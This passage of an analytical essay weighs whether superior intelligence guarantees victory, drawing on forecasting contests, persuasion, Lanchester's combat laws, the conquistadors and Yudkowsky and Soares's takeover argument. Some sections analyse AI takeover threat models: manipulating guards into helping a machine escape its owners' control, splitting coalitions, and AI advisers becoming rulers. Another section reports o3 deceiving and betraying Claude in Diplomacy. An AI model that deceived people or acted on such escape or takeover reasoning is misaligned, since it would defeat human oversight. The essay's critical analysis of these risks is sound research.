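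Martin and Hofman's limit depends on how well their simulation matches real sharing. People don't share posts at random, so a forecaster who knew enough about each follower might do better than the simulation allows. Their result shows that chance could account for the unexplained variance, but it doesn't rule out missing data as the cause. Of the three studies, only the Music Lab experiments observed the effect of chance directly.

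### The Brier score and its floor

Forecasters of world events usually give probabilities, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The *Brier score* measures how close their probabilities were to what happened. For each question, it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

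Suppose an event has a probability $p$ of happening and the forecaster gives it a probability $f$. The average score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

A forecaster can remove the second term by setting $f = p$, but the first stays the same whatever the forecast. If the chance of an election upset is 30%, the best possible average score is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Forecasts of 10% and 50% both average 0.25, and a forecast of 0% averages 0.30.

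This floor depends on the questions. A forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will average 0.25 on fair coin tosses but less than 0.01 on events with a 99% chance. A low score can therefore mislead. About 6% of the families in the Fragile Families data had faced eviction, so giving every family a 6% chance would score about $0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.056$, which looks excellent but doesn't help identify which families were at risk. For layoffs, which affected 21%, the same approach would score 0.166. The organisers therefore used a *skill score*, the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of this simple guess. A skill score of 0.05 for evictions would mean a Brier score of about 0.054 instead of 0.056.

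The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. Imagine 300 possible upsets that public information puts at 30% each. An insider knows that 100 of them really have an 80% chance and the other 200 only 5%. These average 30%, so the public forecast is calibrated, and 0.21 is the best score anyone can get from public information. The insider's floor is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8 \times 0.2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.05 \times 0.95) = 0.085.$$

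A group of forecasters can be perfectly calibrated and no longer improving even though someone who knows more could score much better. An error is irreducible only relative to the available information, and a more intelligent forecaster may be able to collect more information or learn more from what is already available.

### AI forecasters against the public and superforecasters

Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which measured how reliably people could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skill clearly matters here, and ordinary forecasters are well below the ceiling.

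AI systems now forecast better than the public, but in these reports they still trailed superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5, then the best model, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about one year of progress, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

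AI systems already seem to match superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The test gives no reason to think either is better, but it doesn't prove that they are equal.

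Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters seldom updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, though research shows that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

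Good Judgment's other main objection was that the AI systems might be copying the crowd's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters see the crowd's current probability when they make their forecasts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the displayed price. ForecastBench converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score $B$ into the index $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, on which higher is better. The table gives Dominus's figures from August 2026 and the Brier scores calculated from them.

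| Forecaster, market questions | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the basic models did barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With it, they would have done better by copying it than by adjusting it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. That comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they were given one from ten days earlier.

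Only Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close to showing an edge over the market, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, the chance of getting a result this good by luck alone was 0.4% for Cassi AI and 1.7% for the superforecasters. This is reasonable evidence that both add information beyond the market price, though the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

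Metaculus, a site where people post and score forecasts, runs a more recent comparison between a team of its best AI forecasters (bots) and a team of ten professional human forecasters (Pros). Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The latest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

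| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual Pros still had an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But the bots gained on the Pros quickly after mid-2025, and by the summer of 2026 the difference between the teams was far too small to distinguish from luck.

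On 5 September 2026 an AI bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants and questions on topics such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak. Bots also took second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cup is a weaker test than the team comparison because it may not attract the best human forecasters, and because luck strongly affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants.

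All these contests cover events a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, lists several kinds of forecast at which AI systems have not yet been shown to do well. These include long-range forecasts, which take years to check, and *conditional* forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

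Planners depend on conditional forecasts because they need to know what would follow from each option, but even an accurate forecast can mislead them. Voters often punish a government for a weak economy, so an opposition victory may predict a bad year without causing it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes. Until such tests produce results, the recent contests are better evidence of how well AI systems can foresee events than of how well they could cause them.

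### Are trained people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that greater intelligence would bring little advantage in some of the areas people worry about most. They accepted that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attributed largely to speed. But they thought that in some other fields much of the error is irreducible, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

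*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. It compares them with beliefs about protein structure, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example shows that a long plateau in human methods is weak evidence of a limit on what can be predicted. But elections may have less hidden order than proteins, which follow fixed physical laws and don't react to forecasts.

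The forecasting results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In the summer of 2026, a team of trained people still did as well as the best bots. We would expect this if both were close to the same limit, but also if the bots were on their way past human performance, as chess engines were in the 1990s. The Pros' results may not show what people can do alone, because many human forecasters now use AI for research. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this, because they think the right comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI's help. That makes their claim harder to refute with a contest between people and machines.

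Their stronger claim, that people are near the limit of what is predictable, is easier to test, because two forecasters who both knew the best possible probabilities would always agree. In Metaculus's spring contest, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams must therefore have given different probabilities, and at most one of them can have been right on each question. If forecasts $a$ and $b$ differ and the outcome is $o$, their average has a Brier score of

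$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(a-o)^2+(b-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters therefore gives a better score than either gets alone, if they ever disagree. If they typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging improves the score by 0.01, more than half of what language models gain on ForecastBench in a year. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although that difference could be due to luck.

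Other evidence suggests that forecasts can still improve somewhat. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI company Preseen, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems are not close to their ceiling because some of their flaws are easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages that a person can. Some AI systems also seem to make money in prediction markets, which would be hard if prices already reflected everything predictable. The company FutureSearch had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June, according to the Hindustan Times, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second figure is weak evidence because thousands of people trade on these markets and reporters write about the biggest winners.

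None of this shows how much forecasts could still improve. The superforecasters improved on the market's Brier score of 0.100, reaching 0.083 on their 57 questions, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.083 is irreducible. We could find out by continuing to improve AI forecasters and seeing where their scores level off. If systems with different methods and better data all stopped at about the same score, that would be good evidence of a ceiling, though the protein example suggests that a new method could still exceed it.

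### Persuading people

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuasion, which forecasting contests can't test. A direct test would have AI systems and professional canvassers ask similar groups of strangers for the same donation. If the AI systems persuaded three times as many people to give, the canvassers could not have been close to the limit of what is achievable.

Even that result wouldn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Someone who gives money to a good cause may be glad to have given it. People may resist much more strongly when asked to hand a password to a stranger or help a machine escape its owners' control. Such an experiment could therefore refute the general idea that human persuaders are near a ceiling but leave open the case that matters most for AI risk.

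A system that is much more persuasive than people can also fail to persuade most of its audience. If canvassers persuade two people in a hundred to donate, a system three times as effective persuades six, and 94 still refuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that election campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, that messages aimed at particular groups have had limited effect, and that people's circumstances and culture influence their votes more than AI-generated content does. These obstacles limit what better arguments can achieve, since an argument can't persuade someone who never hears it. An AI system that millions of people already talk to every day would have less trouble reaching voters than a campaign that has to pay for their attention.

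### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could also limit manipulation. Chaos makes small errors grow until a forecast fails, and they report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If that chaos affects what people do, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond to what it said, which would make precise, long-term control over that person harder.

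Heninger and Johnson present this only as a possibility. Neurons also behave non-chaotically in some conditions, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. The argument works only if tiny disturbances keep growing from molecules up to decisions. If some intermediate level of the brain averages them out, they may never affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they don't identify which ones.

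Critics can reply that a manipulator often doesn't need to predict any particular person. Suppose it asks 10,000 people for a donation, and each has a 6% chance of saying yes, independently of the others. It can't tell who will agree, but it can expect about 600 donations, with a standard deviation of only 24. A canvasser with a 2% success rate would expect 200, with a standard deviation of 14. The manipulator's advantage of about 400 donations is predictable even if every decision depends on chaos in someone's brain. The forecast could still fail if a scandal, for example, changed everyone's mood at once, because the decisions would then no longer be independent.

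A manipulator can also adjust to what people say. In a conversation, it only has to guess roughly how someone will react to the next sentence, then try something else if the reply shows it guessed wrong. A controller keeps a chaotic machine steady in a similar way, by making frequent small corrections instead of forecasting far ahead. The comparison is loose because a person, unlike a machine, can become suspicious or end the conversation.

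The reply is weaker when a plan depends on particular people. If only one guard can open a door and he has a 6% chance of agreeing, the plan will probably fail. With 50 such guards, the chance that at least one agrees rises to 95% ($1 - 0.94^{50}$), if the manipulator can ask them all. But suppose one in ten of those who refuse reports the attempt, and a single report ends the plan. Each request then has a 6% chance of success and a 9.4% chance of exposure, so the manipulator succeeds before anyone reports the attempt only about 39% of the time ($0.06/0.154$).

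## Armed conflict: numbers, skill and luck

In chess, a large enough advantage in material outweighs any gap in skill. Armies also fight with unequal material, and in 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a mathematical answer to how much better a smaller force must be to beat a larger one. His answer applies to two forces that only wear each other down, and it depends on how soldiers find their targets.

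### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose two sides have $A$ and $B$ soldiers still fighting. Each soldier on the first side puts enemies out of action at a rate $\alpha$, and each soldier on the second at a rate $\beta$. If soldiers can see individual enemies and aim at them, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A.$$

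Dividing the first equation by the second gives $\alpha A\,dA = \beta B\,dB$. Integrating both sides shows that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, the second side runs out of soldiers first. The sides are evenly matched when

$$\alpha A^2 = \beta B^2,$$

so a side outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective. This is Lanchester's *square law*. Numbers count twice because the larger side has more people shooting and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

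If soldiers know only roughly where the enemy is, they fire into an area and hit more people when more people are there. Losses then depend on the numbers on both sides:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha AB.$$

The same steps show that $\alpha A - \beta B$ stays constant. Under this *linear law*, the outnumbered side needs soldiers only three times as effective, because a larger force gives blind fire more to hit, which cancels one of the two benefits of numbers. If 300 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the finish, they lose about 17 under the square law and 100 under the linear law.

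A good commander can reduce the advantage of numbers without making any soldier shoot better. Suppose 100 soldiers catch an enemy force of 300 in three separate groups of 100 and fight them one at a time. Under the square law, each fight reduces $\alpha A^2$ by $\beta \times 100^2$. To beat all three groups, the 100 soldiers therefore need to be individually just over three times as effective as the enemy, instead of the nine times they would need to match all 300 at once.

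### How well the laws fit real battles

According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, the square law should apply when both sides know where their opponents are and switch to a new target after each kill. Tanks fighting on open ground come close to this. The linear law should apply when both sides know only their opponents' general location, which is close to what happens when artillery shells hidden infantry.

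Real battles seldom follow either law closely. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) found that the square law had failed most historical tests. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concluded that neither law fits the fighting that followed Germany's surprise offensive in December 1944. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Tom Lucas and Turker Turkes added daily records from Kursk, the huge tank battle of 1943. They found that none of the basic laws fits particularly well. They also found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well, which explains why earlier researchers reached different conclusions from the same campaign.

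The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) reports that nine tests in a row failed to establish the square law, all using data the institute had compiled. The institute has a competing combat model, but other people carried out eight of the nine tests independently.

Lanchester may still have understood how a firefight works, despite these failures. A large battle consists of many smaller ones, some of which may follow the square law and others the linear law, while many soldiers may not be fighting at all on a given day. But the failures are a reason not to treat "nine times" or "three times" as measurements of how much skill makes up for numbers. The institute also describes an analysis by a researcher named Willard, who found that the ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly in both of his sets of battles.

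### Does material strength predict victory?

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted explanations of victory into three groups, which credit numbers, technology, or *force employment*, meaning the tactics and doctrine with which armies use what they have. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he thought all three were plausible but nobody had proved any of them, including the popular rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. He also admitted that predictions based on force employment had a poor record.

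Biddle himself puts the most weight on force employment. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers who move in the open in large groups will probably die. Armies survive by using what he calls the *modern system*, in which soldiers spread out, hide, and move in small units while other units fire at the enemy to keep them under cover. Commanders combine infantry, tanks and artillery, and keep reserves well behind the front. Armies that don't do all this suffer more with each new generation of enemy weapons, while those that do are much less affected. In Lanchester's terms, hiding forces the enemy to fire at areas instead of targets, which moves the fight from the square law towards the linear law and makes numbers less valuable.

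According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, Biddle tested his theory on three campaigns that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology, then on statistics and computer simulations. His theory did better each time. But he also chose the cases and decided how to judge force employment in them, and force employment is much harder to judge objectively than the number of tanks.

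Other researchers disagree about how badly material strength predicts results. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the usual measure, the ratio between two states' military capabilities, predicts the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing. This seems to support Biddle, but a new measure built from the same data with machine learning predicted about ten times better. Much of the problem was therefore the simple ratio, which failed to use useful information in the material data.

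The ratio predicts outcomes better in studies of wars and battles. Henderson and Bayer's *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* found that relative capabilities affected who won wars between states more than wealth or democracy did. *On the Production of Victory* (2002) examined battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout. Michael Beckley argues in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that skill matters, but that it depends largely on a country's economy because richer countries field more skilled forces.

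Material strength might also look less important than it is, because a government that expects to lose badly will often give in without fighting. The conflicts that do occur are therefore disproportionately ones in which each side thinks it has a chance. Strength could decide most disputes before any fighting starts and still be a poor predictor of who wins when fighting does occur.

### The battle of 73 Easting

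The best-studied example of skill in modern battle comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. About 795,000 coalition troops took part and only 240 died. Biddle (1996) notes in *Victory Misunderstood* that even the best published forecast of casualties was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

On 26 February an American armoured regiment advanced through a sandstorm and ran into an Iraqi brigade near a line on the map called 73 Easting. The Americans had fewer troops and attacked head-on, which normally brings the attacker heavy losses. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

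Biddle argued that the American technology many people credited, especially tank sights that detect heat through dust and darkness, was devastating only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. Their lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air attacks, many crews had left their tanks for shelters, and some mistook the first explosions for another air raid.

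Researchers built a minute-by-minute computer simulation of the battle so they could change one thing at a time and rerun it. The table shows some of the results.

| Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US heat-detecting sights | US air supremacy | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Poor | Given | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Dug in | None | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Dug in | Given | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
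| Poor | Given | No | Yes | 39 |
| Poor | None | No | Yes | 16 |
| Poor | None | No | No | 40 |

Correcting only one Iraqi mistake made little difference, but with both corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The Americans went from destroying 43 vehicles for each one they lost to destroying about 0.6. A properly dug-in tank stays hidden until its own crew sees the enemy, so the long range of the American sights no longer helped. Lanchester's equations give each side a fixed effectiveness, but here the Americans' effectiveness depended mostly on what the Iraqis did.

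Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) describes and answers critics who thought he had overrated this interaction. Daryl Press argued that either American skill or American technology would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin, Press claimed, Iraqi tanks hit American ones at close range but couldn't penetrate their armour. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending or meeting an enemy on the move, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions, and that at Wadi al-Batin at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits but destroyed four American tanks.

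Press and Biddle disagree partly about what needs explaining. Press asked why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle asked why it lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its lopsided victory of 1967. Press may well be right that the coalition would have won either way. Biddle better explains the tiny losses, though much of his evidence comes from one computer model. That model assumed that the Iraqis performed as well as Americans in everything except the two mistakes. The run with almost 50 American losses therefore simulates soldiers of American quality in Iraqi vehicles, rather than the actual Iraqi army dug in more deeply.

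Training exercises provide some evidence, independent of the model, that a skilled force can overcome better equipment. At the US Army's desert training centre, a resident force plays the enemy with simulated Soviet-made tanks and almost always beats visiting units that have the best American tanks. The residents also have the advantage of knowing the ground.

### Clausewitz on chance and friction

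In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards because chance plays such a large part in it. Commanders act on reports that are often late or false. They also face what he called *friction*, the many small difficulties that make even simple things hard in war. Any member of a battalion can cause a delay, and fog can hide an enemy or keep a message from reaching a general. Experience reduces friction but can't remove it. He thought even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an enemy with twice his strength. Biddle's simulation shows how much damage friction can do. When the American vehicles arrived strung out after their long approach, instead of in the tight formation they actually kept, their losses rose from 2 to more than 25.

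### The conquistadors

Some small forces have nevertheless taken over much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming technology.

| Commander | Starting force | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men | Aztec empire, several million people | Took the capital in 1521, about two years after landing |
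| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, larger still | Captured the emperor, then ruled through puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Took enough of them to dominate trade |

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were only part of the reason. Steel armour and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier conquests while their opponents had never faced anything similar.

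Lanchester's laws show the importance of local allies. Cortés's original 500 men would have needed to be 160 times as effective as their opponents to match an Aztec army of at least 80,000 under the linear law, and 25,600 times as effective under the square law. They didn't have to be, because by the final assault his army had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of the total, and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from city-states that resented Aztec rule.

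The conquest of Mexico is therefore poor evidence that a tiny force can defeat a huge one in battle. It is better evidence that a tiny group can gain control of a huge coalition, since the Spaniards later broke their treaties and came to dominate their allies too. Kokotajlo accepts that the Spaniards owed much of their success to diplomacy. Instead of people fighting robots, he suggests imagining people with AI advisers fighting other people, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers.

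Critics also argue that Kokotajlo underrates disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived in an empire already weakened by plague and civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. The last point is his strongest, but Afonso had superior ships and more support from home, and he only had to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. In Peru, plague and civil war probably mattered a great deal. A society that loses many of its people and leaders can also lose its ability to organise, so its strength may fall further than its population.

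Kokotajlo argues that he didn't simply pick the successes, since all three men came from the same small region within a few decades. After choosing Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar case and then found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, and a fair test would also count the expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Such failures don't refute Kokotajlo's claim that small forces *occasionally* succeed, but any estimate of how often they succeed should include them.

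Kokotajlo reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading history books afterwards didn't change his overall opinion. Even if he is right about the conquests, they are more direct evidence about the value of experience than of intelligence, since nobody thinks Cortés won because he was far cleverer than every Aztec leader. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, but the three conquests can't show that it would.

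### Diplomacy and coalitions against a leader

The board game Diplomacy tests the skill that Kokotajlo credits to the conquistadors. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The game has no dice, and every army and fleet is equally strong. A unit can take an occupied province only if it has more support than the defender, so players need support from each other's units. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. If one player gets close to winning, the others have a reason to unite.

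In 2022 Meta's program Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Science* that it played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero was clearly better than its opponents, but together they still took nearly three-quarters of the points. The players were anonymous and didn't know that one of them was a program, so the results don't show how well Cicero would do if everyone recognised it as the strongest player and united against it from the start.

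Negotiation may also have contributed little to Cicero's advantage. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games in 2024 and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deception and persuasion.

Later researchers tried general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. In 2025, Alex Duffy and his collaborators built a version that any such model can play, and found that larger models did best. In one game that Duffy described for the media company Every, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the contest's rules didn't allow. It then betrayed Claude and won. The game illustrates how a coalition can stop a leader and how one member can exploit the others, though a single game can't establish which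 model is the better negotiator.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of how much rivals gain by fighting together. Suppose a leader and three rivals have 100 units each, and the leader's units are four times as effective as the rivals'. If the rivals fight one at a time, the leader beats all three and has 50 units left. If they fight together, their combined strength is $300^2 = 90{,}000$ against the leader's $4 \times 100^2 = 40{,}000$, and they win with a loss of only about 76 units. In general, a leader facing $n$ equal rivals of its own size needs units more than $n$ times as effective to beat them separately (three times in this example) and more than $n^2$ times as effective to beat them together (nine times).

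Coalitions lose some effectiveness because allies have to share plans, wait for one another and agree on who takes the risks. In this example, the coalition could lose up to 55% of its effectiveness this way and still win.

But the coalition needs all three members to win. If one rival stays at home, the other two have a combined strength of $200^2 = 40{,}000$, equal to the leader's, and the two sides destroy each other. The rival that stayed at home still has all 100 units and nobody left to fight, whereas it would have lost about 25 units by joining the coalition. Each rival therefore does best if the other two fight without it, but if all three stay at home, the leader can defeat them one by one. A clever leader can encourage them to stay at home by offering each a separate peace.

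The rivals also have to notice the threat in time. Diplomacy players can see every unit on the board, so they know who is ahead. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace, and his 168 soldiers didn't look like a threat the whole empire had to unite against. He took the emperor hostage before the Incas realized how dangerous he was.

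## The argument that real conflict has no practical ceiling

Pizarro could take the Inca emperor hostage because the Incas didn't expect 168 men to try it. People who think a superintelligence would defeat humanity expect it to find many more moves like that, including some nobody has thought of. They accept that skill has limits in chess and pinball, but think those limits come from narrow rules that a real conflict doesn't have.

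The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book claims that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Yudkowsky had earlier written about rich domains for Arbital, an online reference site. The argument in these writings has roughly four premises and a conclusion:

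1. Machines can become far more capable than people, because human brains are nowhere near the limits of physics.
2. The real world offers vastly more options than any game, so people can't search through all the best strategies.
3. Players can break the expected rules and invent new options, so people can't easily prove that a goal is out of an opponent's reach.
4. The abler side can choose where to fight, so it may need a large advantage in only one or two areas.
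5. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would therefore win, even though nobody can predict how.

### Why surprise is not the same as victory

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* if its best strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search them all, and if its known rules don't let people easily establish that some event can't happen. He puts the abstract games of tic-tac-toe, chess and Go at the narrow end of a scale. He ranks a real-world game of tic-tac-toe as richer than all three, because the players can do things besides mark the grid.

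In a real game of chess, a player could bribe the referees, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent. These examples come from *real is rich*, which argues that almost all real problems are like this because most things in the world affect many others. Even a simple device can be used in ways its designers never intended. One evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, made a clock circuit by using transistors as a radio.

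The third premise goes further by including options that depend on facts the weaker side doesn't know. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes an air conditioner work.

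These examples show that a superintelligence could surprise people, but a surprising opponent can still lose. Arbital accepts that an AI might be unpredictable simply because it searches options that people find difficult, while being less competent than a human overall. *Real is rich* also makes a weaker claim than the fifth step. It gives nearly every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being able to win in ways people can't foresee, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that the superintelligence would win.

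Rich domains give the weaker side more options too. If a chess program is free to bribe the referee, its opponent is free to unplug the computer. The more capable side will probably use the extra options better, but some of them, like unplugging the computer, take almost no skill.

Hoel objects that the clever solutions may not exist. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he compares the expectation of endless shortcuts to the television series *Doctor Who*, whose hero can always think his way out of trouble because the writers arrange it. Real problems involve chaos and limited data, and some probably can't be solved quickly by any method. He is right that some problems have no shortcut, but a superintelligence only needs shortcuts for enough of the problems on one route to its goal.

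Experience with chess programs also suggests that people can understand much of what a stronger player does. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that experts can see the reasons for most of AlphaZero's moves, and can often make sense of the rest after trying a few continuations. This is weaker evidence about the real world, because chess experts know all the rules, unlike the person looking at the air conditioner.

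The fourth premise, about choosing where to fight, is plausible for a side that has the initiative. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, argues that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough, and cites the conquistadors. But a side can't always keep the fight where it is strongest. An AI that is very good at persuading people still runs on computers, and if its opponents go to the data centre to switch it off, it needs some way to stop them.

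Yudkowsky and Soares defend the conclusion by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples of easy predictions. An ice cube will melt in a cup of water, although nobody can predict the path of each molecule, and Stockfish will beat you at chess, although you can't predict its moves. By the same reasoning, we can predict that a superintelligence would win even if we can't describe how.

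This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a detailed story. But the Stockfish prediction is easy because people have watched engines win thousands of games from the normal starting position. The prediction fails if Stockfish starts without its queen and the opponent knows how to trade pieces. There is no comparable record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and nobody knows which side would start at a disadvantage. According to Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

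### A ceiling far above people

Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only that the ceiling is far above people in the skills that decide the conflict, not that there is no ceiling. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes this point about chess, writing, "Dominant doesn't mean perfect". Stockfish beats people even though it misjudges fortresses.

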